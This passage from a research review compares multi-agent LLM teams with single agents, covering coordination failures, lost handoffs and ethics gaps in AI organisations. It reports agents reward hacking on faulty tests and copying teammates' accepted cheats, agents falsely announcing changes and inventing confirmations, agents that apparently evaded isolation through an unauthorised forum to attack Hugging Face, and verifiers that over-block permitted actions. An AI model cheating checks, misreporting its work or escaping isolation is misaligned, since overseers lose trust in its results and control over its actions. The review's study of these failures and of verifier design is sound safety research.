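Most of that advantage comes from where the agents searched. Anthropic had confined the separate agents to each project's core directories, while the team could look anywhere and found about half its bugs outside them. Within the same directories, Anthropic judged the cost per bug to be comparable. The team found bugs at a roughly constant rate, so in its first 6.5 million tokens it would have found about 64, with about 32 in the core directories. That is still more than the separate agents' 21, but one run of each method isn't enough to show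 that a difference of that size is real. The token counts also exclude the text the models read, and 45 agents sharing a forum read a lot of it.

The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the forum helped. A better comparison would let 45 agents search wherever they liked without talking to each other. Coordination may well have helped, since the agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of bug, and Anthropic expects this sort of teamwork to eventually outperform separate agents. But the team missed nine of the 21 bugs that the separate agents found, despite generating four times as many tokens.

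### When agents need each other's code

Anthropic also tried a project whose parts depend on each other. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play on the web. Every version was bad. The games didn't run at human speed, and their interfaces were hard to understand. Assigning teams to programming, art and testing made little difference, and neither did appointing one agent chief executive.

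Groups of 80 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes, but few were accepted into the shared program, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 got most of its changes accepted while still working on shared files. Newer models coordinate better in some respects, but a high acceptance rate may only mean that the agents have stopped working together.

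The computer scientist Diyi Yang, quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, says the best coding agents also lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. This is a much larger loss than that of the centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams on SWE-bench Verified. The size of the loss probably depends on whether the agents have to write parts of the same solution, which would be consistent with Yan's arguments about parallel writing.

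### Teams of small models

A team might still be worthwhile if several cheap models could replace an expensive one. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of small models with a single larger one, using Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. The team had an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and three helpers of the same size, which searched the web, ran code and read files. The single agent had 32 billion parameters and used the tools directly.

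The table shows accuracy in per cent, with step-by-step reasoning switched on for the orchestrator or single agent. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Design | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model without tools | 8.5 | 50.0 | 36.7 | 6.0 |
| 8B single agent with tools | 21.8 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 13.0 |
| 8B team | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 |
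| 8B team without its memory | 21.8 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 18.0 |
| 32B single agent with tools | 23.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 |

The small team tied with the large agent on GAIA, beat it on AIME and scored slightly lower on the other two benchmarks. It averaged 8.5 seconds per question, compared with 34.3 for the large agent.

But the orchestrator achieved its gain on AIME alone. Once it could reason, it stopped calling its helpers on AIME, and it called them only five times across all 198 GPQA questions. The gain probably came from its memory, which held its opening analysis of the question and short notes on each completed step. Without the memory, accuracy on AIME fell back to 36.7%, the same as for the 8B model without tools.

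GAIA is a better test of delegation, because the agents did use their tools. The 8B team answered 38 of 165 questions correctly and the 8B single agent answered 36, a difference too small to be evidence of a gain. The team's helpers were also simpler than the subagents in most designs. Each received a short description of a task, gave one response and stopped, so in practice the system was one agent with a compact memory and tools that contained a model. The compact memory explains much of the team's speed, because the single agents re-read their full history at every turn.

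The conference abstract of *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* states that small teams "consistently outperform" much larger single agents. The later version says only that they can, which fits the results better. *Rethinking Scale* (2026), however, tested open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and found that single agents with tools best balanced performance and cost, while teams that routed tasks between agents added overhead for limited gains. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, small agents kept up with larger ones on simple tasks but fell behind on complex search and coding.

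A company that can afford only one strong model in a team of agents has to decide which agent should use it. Żywot and colleagues recommend investing in the orchestrator. Their results support letting the orchestrator reason, which raised the team's GAIA score from 12.7% to 23.0%, but not making it bigger. With reasoning on throughout, teams with a 32B orchestrator scored between 21.2% and 23.6%, depending on the helpers, while the 8B team scored 24.8%.

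Kim and colleagues found a slight advantage for the opposite arrangement, a weak orchestrator with strong workers. On BrowseComp-Plus, it beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers by two to five points in all three model families. The test used 100 questions, so none of those differences means much by itself. Both arrangements scored below a centralised team using only the stronger model.

### Information lost between subtasks

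Even when work can be divided, each agent must receive the results it depends on. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models plan this. Each model received a list of subtasks and the dependencies between them. It had to assign each subtask to an agent, then specify which results to pass between agents and how much to shorten them. A simulator scored the plan without running the agents.

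On plans with 10 subtasks, the nine models omitted fewer than one necessary handoff on average. With 100 subtasks, the average ranged from 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 22.7 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini. Some strong models omitted many handoffs on even larger plans. Claude Opus 4.8 included 98% of the necessary handoffs with 500 subtasks but only 44% with 1,000, omitting about 870. Gemini 3.1 Pro still included all of them with 1,000 subtasks.

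Adding agents stopped improving scores fairly early. Raising the maximum from 16 agents to 64 more than doubled the number the models used but barely changed the scores. Among plans with 100 subtasks, quality was almost uncorrelated with the number of agents (−0.02) but fairly strongly correlated with the share of handoffs they included (0.61).

That second correlation is partly built into the simulator. If a plan omits a handoff, the simulator halves the quality of the missing result, then takes the geometric mean of the quality of all the next subtask's inputs. A subtask with one perfect input and one missing input therefore starts at √(1 × 0.5) = 0.71. When Ren and colleagues removed the penalty, the quality gap between Gemini and Doubao shrank from 0.247 to 0.011. In practice, a missing result might ruin the next step, or the agent might notice and look it up again. The counts of forgotten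 handoffs are better evidence than the quality scores because they don't depend on the penalty.

The simulator also roughly quantifies the trade-off between crowding an agent's context and losing information in handoffs between agents. The table shows average plan quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the same 50 workflows at increasing context limits per agent.

| Context limit (tokens) | Single agent | Team |
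|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.423 | 0.725 |
| 32,000 | 0.649 | 0.821 |
| 64,000 | 0.792 | 0.852 |
| 128,000 | 0.852 | 0.859 |

With a small context, the single agent loses information because it has to keep compressing its earlier results, and a team avoids much of that loss. At 128,000 tokens the team's advantage is nearly gone, and the single agent does better on the workflows with 10, 20 and 50 subtasks. But the simulator assumes that an agent uses its whole context perfectly until it is full. Real models start to overlook things well before that, so a team may remain useful at larger context sizes than the table suggests.

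To check the simulator, Ren and colleagues compared its scores for six models with the quality of real runs in Claude Code. The correlation was 0.82, but it fell to 0.42 when they left out one model, and the simulator didn't predict the time or tokens that real runs used. They also used the simulator to look for a single extra handoff that would improve the plan for each of 20 real tasks, then ran each plan with and without it. The average score rose from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5 with the extra handoff, with the same agents doing the same subtasks.

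## Failures that arise between agents

When an orchestrator doesn't pass on a result, the worker that needed it can fail even if it does its own job well. Agents in a team can also duplicate work, leave a problem for another agent to handle, agree too early or copy a teammate's misconduct. A single agent avoids these failures because it has no teammates.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted failures in multi-agent systems into 14 modes. Six experts read records from seven popular systems, covering more than 200 tasks, and revised the definitions of the modes until independent annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88). A language model then labelled more than 1,600 runs. The table shows each mode's share of all failures.

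| Category | Failure mode | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring a requirement of the task | 11.8 |
| | Acting outside the assigned role | 1.5 |
| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7 |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8 |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4 |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2 |
| | Not asking about something unclear | 6.8 |
| | Drifting from the task | 7.4 |
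| | Withholding information | 0.85 |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9 |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2 |
| Verification | Ending too early | 6.2 |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2 |
| | Checking wrongly | 9.1 |

Only three modes clearly require a second agent: acting outside a role, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. Together they account for about 4% of the failures. A single agent can also repeat steps or stop too early, although working in a team may make these failures more common. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) likewise distinguishes failures that arise only in groups from those that interaction makes more or less likely. Cemri and colleagues' percentages cover only teams, so they don't show how many failures a single agent would have avoided.

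The shares also depend on the sampled systems, which mostly wrote software or solved mathematics problems and ran on models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4o. Automatic labels are another weakness, since *MAESTRO* (2026) found that model judges can assign different causes to the same failed run.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, wrong checks appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, because an agent that approves a wrong final answer has both checked wrongly and failed.

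### Requirements that get lost or weakened

In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator builds AI applications with the help of subagents that receive only what it writes in each request. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had a detail that the application needed, such as the name of a data field, but never passed it to a subagent. On compliance-review tasks, these builds averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the rest. The true rate of lost details is probably higher, because the count excludes details that the orchestrator passed on too late. The orchestrators that omitted details may also have made other mistakes, so the omissions may not explain the whole difference in scores.

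Instructions can also go to the wrong agent. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested 27 models on writing the prompts for a team of agents. In one arrangement with two similar handoff instructions, the models gave each instruction to a role that shouldn't have it about a quarter of the time, and left each one out in 8% to 10% of cases.

A warning can reach the next agent but be worded too weakly to stop an unsafe action. Suppose one airline agent records that nobody may rewrite the booking until the customer agrees. The next agent's summary notes that the customer's agreement is "still outstanding", and a third agent reads this and rewrites the booking. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of change in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. They confirmed that the earlier agent had found the problem, kept permissions the same and varied only the handoff. Handoffs that stated directly what was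 blocking the action preserved every safety block. Summaries, and plans that incorporated the warning, repeatedly weakened those blocks.

One remedy is to stop agents from paraphrasing the rules. In a design from *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), the orchestrator copies each mandatory requirement word for word and attaches a condition that software can test. This protects only the requirements that the orchestrator identifies.

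Even a clear message doesn't help if the recipient ignores it. In *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents sometimes wrote the same function and overwrote details of each other's work. Agents also announced changes they hadn't made, and left questions unanswered while both kept working on assumptions that might conflict. *AECP* (2026) addresses the false announcements by checking each agent's code against the commitments it has recorded.

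### Business gains and ethical losses

Dividing up the work can also remove ethical limits. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 12 simulated tasks in which business goals conflict with ethical ones. In ten of them, a consultancy has to write a proposal. These tasks draw on US enforcement cases, such as one over a bank's discriminatory lending. The other two require a program, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

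The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in two settings but stayed the same on the recommender. The two GPT models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team. GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send correctly formatted emails.

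Single agents refused more of the consulting requests, and a refusal received the top ethics score, but this accounts for only about 22% of Opus 4.1's consulting gap. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal gave the single agent's proposals an average of 0.72 and the team's 0.38. Only one crowdworker rated each proposal, so the study can't measure how much raters would agree.

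In the consulting teams, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended not to consider ethics. Colleagues ignored agents who objected, then stopped emailing them. In one software run, the team promised in its documentation to minimise misinformation, but another agent's ranking code gave articles extra points for containing it. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. This looks more like a bug than a decision to put profit first, so some of the measured ethics gap is probably due to poor coordination.

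### Problems that nobody owns

People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, which social psychologists explain as diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that would prevent a harm when working alone are similarly less likely to do so in a team. They gave the two software tasks to teams of one project manager and eight coders, using five Claude models and running each combination about 30 times.

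On the sepsis task, the safety score is the share of cases that the finished program catches. Teams running Claude Mythos Preview scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent, and teams running Opus 4.6 or 4.7 scored about 35 points lower. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, the gap was five points or less. On the recommender task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily make a safer team, and a good result on one task may not carry over to another.

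The table shows how much each change improved the team's safety score, in percentage points, after adjusting for the model. The recommender's score is the share of recommended articles that aren't misinformation.

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Add a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Name a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Publish a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Add both a lead and a document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
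| Use a single agent instead | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The project manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. Naming a lead worked well on sepsis but had almost no effect on the recommender. Combining the two changes was the most reliable option, though it recovered only about two thirds of the recommender gap.

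Group chat raised Mythos Preview's sepsis score by 54 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by three. Srinivasan and colleagues tried reviews by dedicated reviewers, by fellow coders and by the manager. None consistently closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to test the safety of the whole system.

To look for the cause, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished system on real data, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often on the sepsis task, although they had nine agents that could have done so. Adjusting for these behaviours reduced the sepsis gap from 24.1 points to 3.9, but the recommender gap only from 12.4 to 10.4.

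Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the sepsis results much better than the recommender results. Even the sepsis analysis doesn't prove the cause, because the researchers didn't assign these behaviours at random. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's final result before labelling them, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

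A higher safety score doesn't always mean better work. The researchers designed both tasks so that no program could meet the safety and business goals together, and a program that treats every patient gets a perfect safety score. A safety lead can therefore raise the score just by making the team more cautious, which hospitals may want, even if the team doesn't diagnose sepsis more accurately.

### Agreement without evidence

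Agents may also accept a wrong answer because their teammates do. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identified 2,677 runs in which a group made its decision badly. In 1,913 of them, the agents agreed too early. The most common reason, in 1,053 runs, was that agents took each other's agreement as evidence. In another 571, the group stayed fixed on an early answer.

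In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. This tendency also gave them some protection against members who deliberately supplied bad information.

False agreement can also reinforce itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how each agent that moves towards the apparent majority makes that majority look stronger to the rest. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models conform more to a group they belong to, and recommends collecting each agent's judgement before it sees the others'. Collecting judgements this way can reduce conformity, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the models already share.

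Mutual critique can suppress a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which critics talked a correct minority out of its view. In another case, later agents in a pipeline gave a confident forecast without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence.

### How cheating spreads

Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how it spreads. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

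When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Experiments with planted records support a causal effect. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

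When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. The record contained working code as well as apparent permission, and no honest solution could pass the test.

Vaid also tested an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats in the record went on to cheat. It's unclear how much of this came from seeing the rejected work, because the rate of cheating without exposure depends on what agents expect. In another experiment, 33% of agents cheated before any teammate had submitted anything, because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the instructions left that out, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

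Warnings worked better before the system accepted a cheat. After an honest agent warned the team chat about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

The cheating also carried over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so clearing the context removed most of the effect.

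In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. All the experiments used programming problems with a faulty test, and most began with a cheat that Vaid had planted.

Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory, when agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Infobae's report on an analysis by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, the agents were supposed to be isolated but communicated through an unauthorised forum. After agents on the forum found a way to attack, more than 90% of the 533 active there joined in. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have attacked alone.

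### Giving a checker enough independence

A separate prompt doesn't make a checker independent of its team. In one of Shen and colleagues' runs, a coder agent approved a teammate's plan that maximised misinformation, although the coder's own ranking method was more balanced.

A checker can still be useful when it belongs to the team. Srinivasan and colleagues made their safety lead a team member, but gave it responsibility for the whole system and let it repair any part. On the consulting tasks, they gave this job to an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command. With Opus 4.1, teams with that lead scored higher on ethics than the single agent.

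For the airline, this suggests a verifier that reads the customer's own words and the reservation rather than another agent's summary. It should give its verdict before it sees its teammates' opinions, and it should be able to stop the booking change. Rejected work also needs careful handling, because other agents can copy the cheats in it. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would prevent copying. A reviewer that also rejects the copies can keep them out of the finished product, but the team still wastes effort producing them.

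Better-defined roles can prevent some failures before a checker has to catch them. Cemri and colleagues changed ChatDev, a simulated software company, so that junior agents could no longer end discussions that a senior agent should decide. Success on a set of 32 programs rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. Separately, they let agents keep revising work until the agent acting as chief technology officer approved it, and success rose from the same 25.0% to 40.6%. These gains are only three and five programs, so they are encouraging but far from conclusive.

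Role design can specify who owns a file, who needs a result and who decides when the work is finished, so it should reduce duplicated work, missing handoffs and problems that everyone leaves to someone else. It's less likely to help when an agent acts against its own reasoning, the second most common failure in Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, or when every agent believes the same wrong answer.

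## Whether checkers reduce policy violations without losing completed tasks

A test of a verifier has to count completed tasks as well as policy violations. An airline's verifier could prevent every forbidden refund by blocking all refunds, but a useful one also has to let permitted refunds through.

### Counting both at once

Each run either completes its task or doesn't, and either breaks a rule or doesn't. That gives four outcomes.

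| | No violation | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Safe success | Unsafe success |
| Task not completed | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |

An agent's success rate and violation rate don't determine its safe success rate, which is how often it completes a task without breaking a rule. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks and breaks a rule in 30% of its runs. Its safe success rate is 30% if every violation happens in a successful run, and 60% if every violation happens in a failed run. In general, with success rate S and violation rate V, the safe success rate is at least S − V (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of S and 1 − V.

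Overall success rates can also mislead. On τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks, an agent that refused every request could pass up to 24 (48%), because refusing is correct on those. GPT 5.4 completed slightly fewer tasks (46%) in all four runs. It therefore helps to report tasks that call for a refusal separately from tasks that call for a change.

Estimates of unsafe success also depend on what counts as a violation. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for tasks that an agent completes through violations, including made-up confirmations and false statements about policy. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that, by that standard, 27% to 78% of the τ-bench runs that the benchmark passed contained a violation. Rabinovich and colleagues found much lower rates when they counted only skipped lookups.

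### High interception, little safe success

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured safe success with and without a verifier in *The Verifier Tax*. They tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. Each model attempted every task three times in each of three designs, for 2,970 runs in total.

The baseline was a single agent. Triad added a planner and a verifier, with the same model in every role. Its verifier judged each proposed action without seeing the written policy. Triad-Safety also gave the verifier the policy's safety rules. A blocked agent could revise its action, but after three rejections in one turn the system accepted the last proposal anyway. The table shows average rates in per cent.

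| Model and design | Airline success | Airline safe success | Retail success | Retail safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, single agent | 22.7 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS, Triad | 25.3 | 0.7 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS, Triad-Safety | 23.3 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM, single agent | 28.7 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| GLM, Triad | 26.0 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| GLM, Triad-Safety | 25.3 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

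Safe success never rose above 5.3%. The clearest improvement was in GLM's airline runs, where Triad raised safe successes from one to eight out of 150 runs and cut unsafe success from 28.0% to 20.7%. Triad adds a planner as well as a verifier, so either could have caused the improvement. Giving the verifier the safety rules made no clear difference.

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the non-compliant actions that GPT-OSS proposed in retail episodes. Their introduction and conclusion describe this figure as a share of episodes, but their results section defines it as a share of non-compliant proposals. Their audit still recorded data-integrity violations (invented or unsupported identifiers) in 93.7% of the same model's retail episodes.

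Violations that the verifier missed can't explain the 93.7% figure, which requires violations in more than 600 of GPT-OSS's 690 retail runs with a verifier. Verifiers rejected about 2,500 proposals in the whole study. Even if all those rejections were correct and came from GPT-OSS's retail runs, an interception rate of 94.1% would leave only about 160 missed violations.

The verifier and the audit probably applied different rules. The verifier's prompt required it to approve any search for a customer's ID, because an agent has to search before it can confirm who the customer is. In one baseline run, a customer was reluctant to share identifying details, and the agent searched for a "John Doe" with the zip code 12345. The audit counts an invented identity as a violation, but the verifier would have had to approve that search under its prompt.

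The paper is inconsistent about what the 93.7% figure measures. It describes the figure as a share of all retail episodes in one place, of the model's safety failures in another, and of its unsafe successes in a third. On the last reading, it would amount to only about 19% of episodes.

### Whether the audit counts too much

The audit's definition of a data-integrity violation includes any identifier "not grounded in retrieved environment state". Taken literally, this covers an airline agent that looks up a reservation by the number the customer typed, because the number didn't come from a tool.

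One of the paper's examples suggests that the audit was too strict. A customer asks to cancel a flight and gives a reservation number and user ID. The verifier blocks the refund because the booking is more than 24 hours old. The agent explains the rule, still refuses when the customer objects, and transfers the case to a human. Sah and colleagues present this as a safe recovery, and the run passed the benchmark. But the run used GPT-OSS with Triad-Safety on an airline task, a combination for which they report no safe successes. Unless the example came from outside the main runs, the audit must have counted it as unsafe.

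The violations are also oddly concentrated in completed runs. GPT-OSS completed 107 of its 450 airline runs, and the audit found a violation in 106 of those 107. The published rates for each kind of violation imply that at most 13 of the 343 failed runs contained one. Some failed runs may have ended before the agent tried to change anything, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. The safe success rates are therefore probably too low, though the published figures don't show by how much.

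Sah and colleagues attribute the poor results to agents that can't recover after a block, but their figures only weakly support this. Runs in which the verifier rejected something but no tool returned an error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither a rejection nor an error, so the agents failed most tasks whether or not the verifier intervened. The study gives better evidence that, for two weak models, a verifier hardly changed how many tasks the agent completed.

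### Naming the missing step

PolicyGuard, which checks each proposed change against the whole conversation, did better with stronger models. Its prompt contains the written policy and a checklist for the relevant tool. A model wrote the checklist from the policy beforehand. Kang and colleagues used the same model as agent and verifier, so the gains don't come from a stronger checker. They also tested ToolGuard, a system by Zwerdling and colleagues that turns a policy into Python code that checks each proposed change.

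The table shows pass^4 and the number of tasks of each kind that the agent completed in all four runs.

| Agent | Checker | pass^4 | Refusals (of 24) | Changes (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 0.46 | 18 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | 0.52 | 21 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | 0.58 | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 0.72 | 23 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 0.58 | 24 | 5 |
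| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 0.78 | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 0.48 | 18 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 0.44 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 0.60 | 24 | 6 |

PolicyGuard raised pass^4 by 12, 6 and 12 points for the three agents, mostly on tasks that called for a refusal. In total, the agents gained 13 of these tasks and lost none. On tasks that required a change, they gained seven and lost five, a difference that could easily be chance. PolicyGuard made the agents much more reliable at refusing forbidden requests without measurably reducing their ability to carry out permitted ones.

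Gemini improved only in consistency. Its average success rate stayed at about 70%, but its successes fell more often on the same tasks. The weaker GPT 5.4-mini gained 16 points when another copy of the model checked its work, which fits the earlier calculation that weaker agents leave more errors for a verifier to catch.

Kang and colleagues found almost no improvement outside the airline tasks. With GPT 5.4, pass^4 rose from 0.596 to 0.605 in retail and from 0.193 to 0.202 in telecom, a gain of one task out of 114 in each.

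The verifier also made mistakes on permitted changes. In one of Gemini's tasks, the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the verifier blocked the change because the reply wasn't literally "yes". In another, it required the agent to offer insurance again after the customer had declined it. Gemini completed both tasks in all four runs without a checker, but with PolicyGuard it completed the first in one run and the second in two.

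### Checking itself or using a separate check

To test whether a second look alone explained the gain, Kang and colleagues had GPT 5.4 review each change it was about to make, using the same policy and checklist as the separate verifier. Self-checking raised pass^4 by four points, from 0.46 to 0.50, compared with 12 points for PolicyGuard. The agent consistently refused 20 of the 24 forbidden requests with self-checking and all 24 with the separate verifier.

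The result agrees with Khullar and colleagues' finding that models judge their own recent work too favourably, so it is plausible that a separate check helps. But the difference is only four tasks on one model, which could be due to chance.

### Why the conversation matters

Kang and colleagues also removed the conversation between customer and agent from the verifier's input, leaving the policy, the agent's tool calls and their results. The verifier then let nothing through in 104 runs on tasks that required a change. With the conversation included, the agent succeeded in 26% of runs on these tasks using the same version of the verifier.

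The airline's policy requires the customer's explicit agreement before any change, and the verifier was instructed to treat a step as unmet if the record contained no evidence of it. The customer's "yes" was in the dialogue, so without the dialogue the verifier never had evidence of consent. It had a 99% success rate on forbidden requests because it blocked almost everything.

No amount of reasoning can fix this. The call that books a flight looks the same whether or not the customer has agreed to it. Let p be the chance that a call complies with the policy, given both the call and its history. Kang and colleagues show that a guard that sees only the call has at least this much extra squared error on average:

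E[Var(p | call)]

Suppose an agent makes identical booking calls, half after the user has clearly said "yes" and half before the user has answered. Then p is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. A guard's best estimate is that each call has a 50% chance of being permitted, which gives an extra error of 0.25.

Kang and colleagues count 43 requirements in the airline policy and conclude that a guard that sees only the tool call cannot check 29 of them. According to their catalogue, 10 of those 29 depend only on a database record that code can look up, such as one showing whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. The other 19 involve the conversation, and code checks those less well.

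### Why code guards hurt two models

ToolGuard improved GPT 5.4's refusals without reducing the number of changes it completed consistently. But completed changes fell from 13 to five for Sonnet and from six to three for Gemini. ToolGuard blocked 71% to 79% of the changes that the three agents proposed, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard. Sonnet's count could fall the most because it had been completing more permitted changes than the other agents.

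A blocked agent also has to work out what to do next. ToolGuard returned a fixed error message, and agents often retried with different arguments instead of completing the missing step. Gemini recovered from these blocks less reliably than the other models.

On tasks where the policy permitted a change, Sonnet without a checker skipped a required lookup in 14.7% of the changes it executed. That share rose to 35.5% with ToolGuard and fell to 4.2% with PolicyGuard. ToolGuard's code reads some records itself, so it may have checked records that the agent didn't look up. PolicyGuard helped less with GPT 5.4, where the share fell from 33.8% to 29.1%.

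The comparison may also depend on how the researchers set up ToolGuard. The PolicyGuard paper describes ToolGuard as unable to read the conversation, but a later paper by the same three researchers says it can use conversation history. This version of ToolGuard blocked too much, but the results don't show that code guards necessarily do.

### Guiding the whole procedure

That later paper tested PolicyGuide, which tracks each open request through a flowchart of the policy and gives the agent the next unmet step. A model creates the flowchart before any customer arrives. Kang and colleagues used GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier.

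| pass^4 | No checker | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Retail (114 tasks) | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Telecom (114 tasks) | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 |

The telecom gain is far too large to be chance, with a 95% interval of 32 to 53 points. The retail gain is two tasks and could be chance, since its interval runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 10.5. On airline tasks, PolicyGuide clearly beat the agent without a checker but did not clearly beat PolicyGuard.

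Much of the difference comes from the telecom policy. Kang and colleagues found that 27 of its 50 requirements must be met in a set order, compared with two of 43 in the airline policy and one of 28 in the retail policy. To fix a customer's mobile data, the agent has to check for service, ask the customer to change a setting, wait for the result and test again. Customers make many of these changes on their own phones, so the agent may never propose a tool call for PolicyGuard to inspect. PolicyGuide can correct the agent before it gives the customer the next instruction.

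The researchers removed parts of PolicyGuide one at a time to see which mattered. In one version, the agent had the flowchart in its prompt but no verifier. In the other, the verifier worked from the policy text instead of the flowchart. The retail and telecom figures come from sets of 40 tasks.

| pass^4 | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0.460 | 0.575 | 0.250 |
| Flowchart in the agent's prompt | 0.480 | 0.350 | 0.325 |
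| Verifier with policy text | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.350 |
| PolicyGuide | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.675 |

The flowchart alone had little effect on performance in airline and telecom and lowered it considerably in retail. This resembles Oota and colleagues' finding that giving an agent a plan as text doesn't reliably help. Most of the telecom gain required both the flowchart and a separate component that tracked the agent's position in it.

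The retail column makes PolicyGuide look better than the full test does. PolicyGuide completed six more of these 40 tasks in all four runs than the agent without a checker, but only two more of all 114. If both comparisons use the same runs, it must have completed four fewer of the other 74.

### More success, but as many unsafe successes

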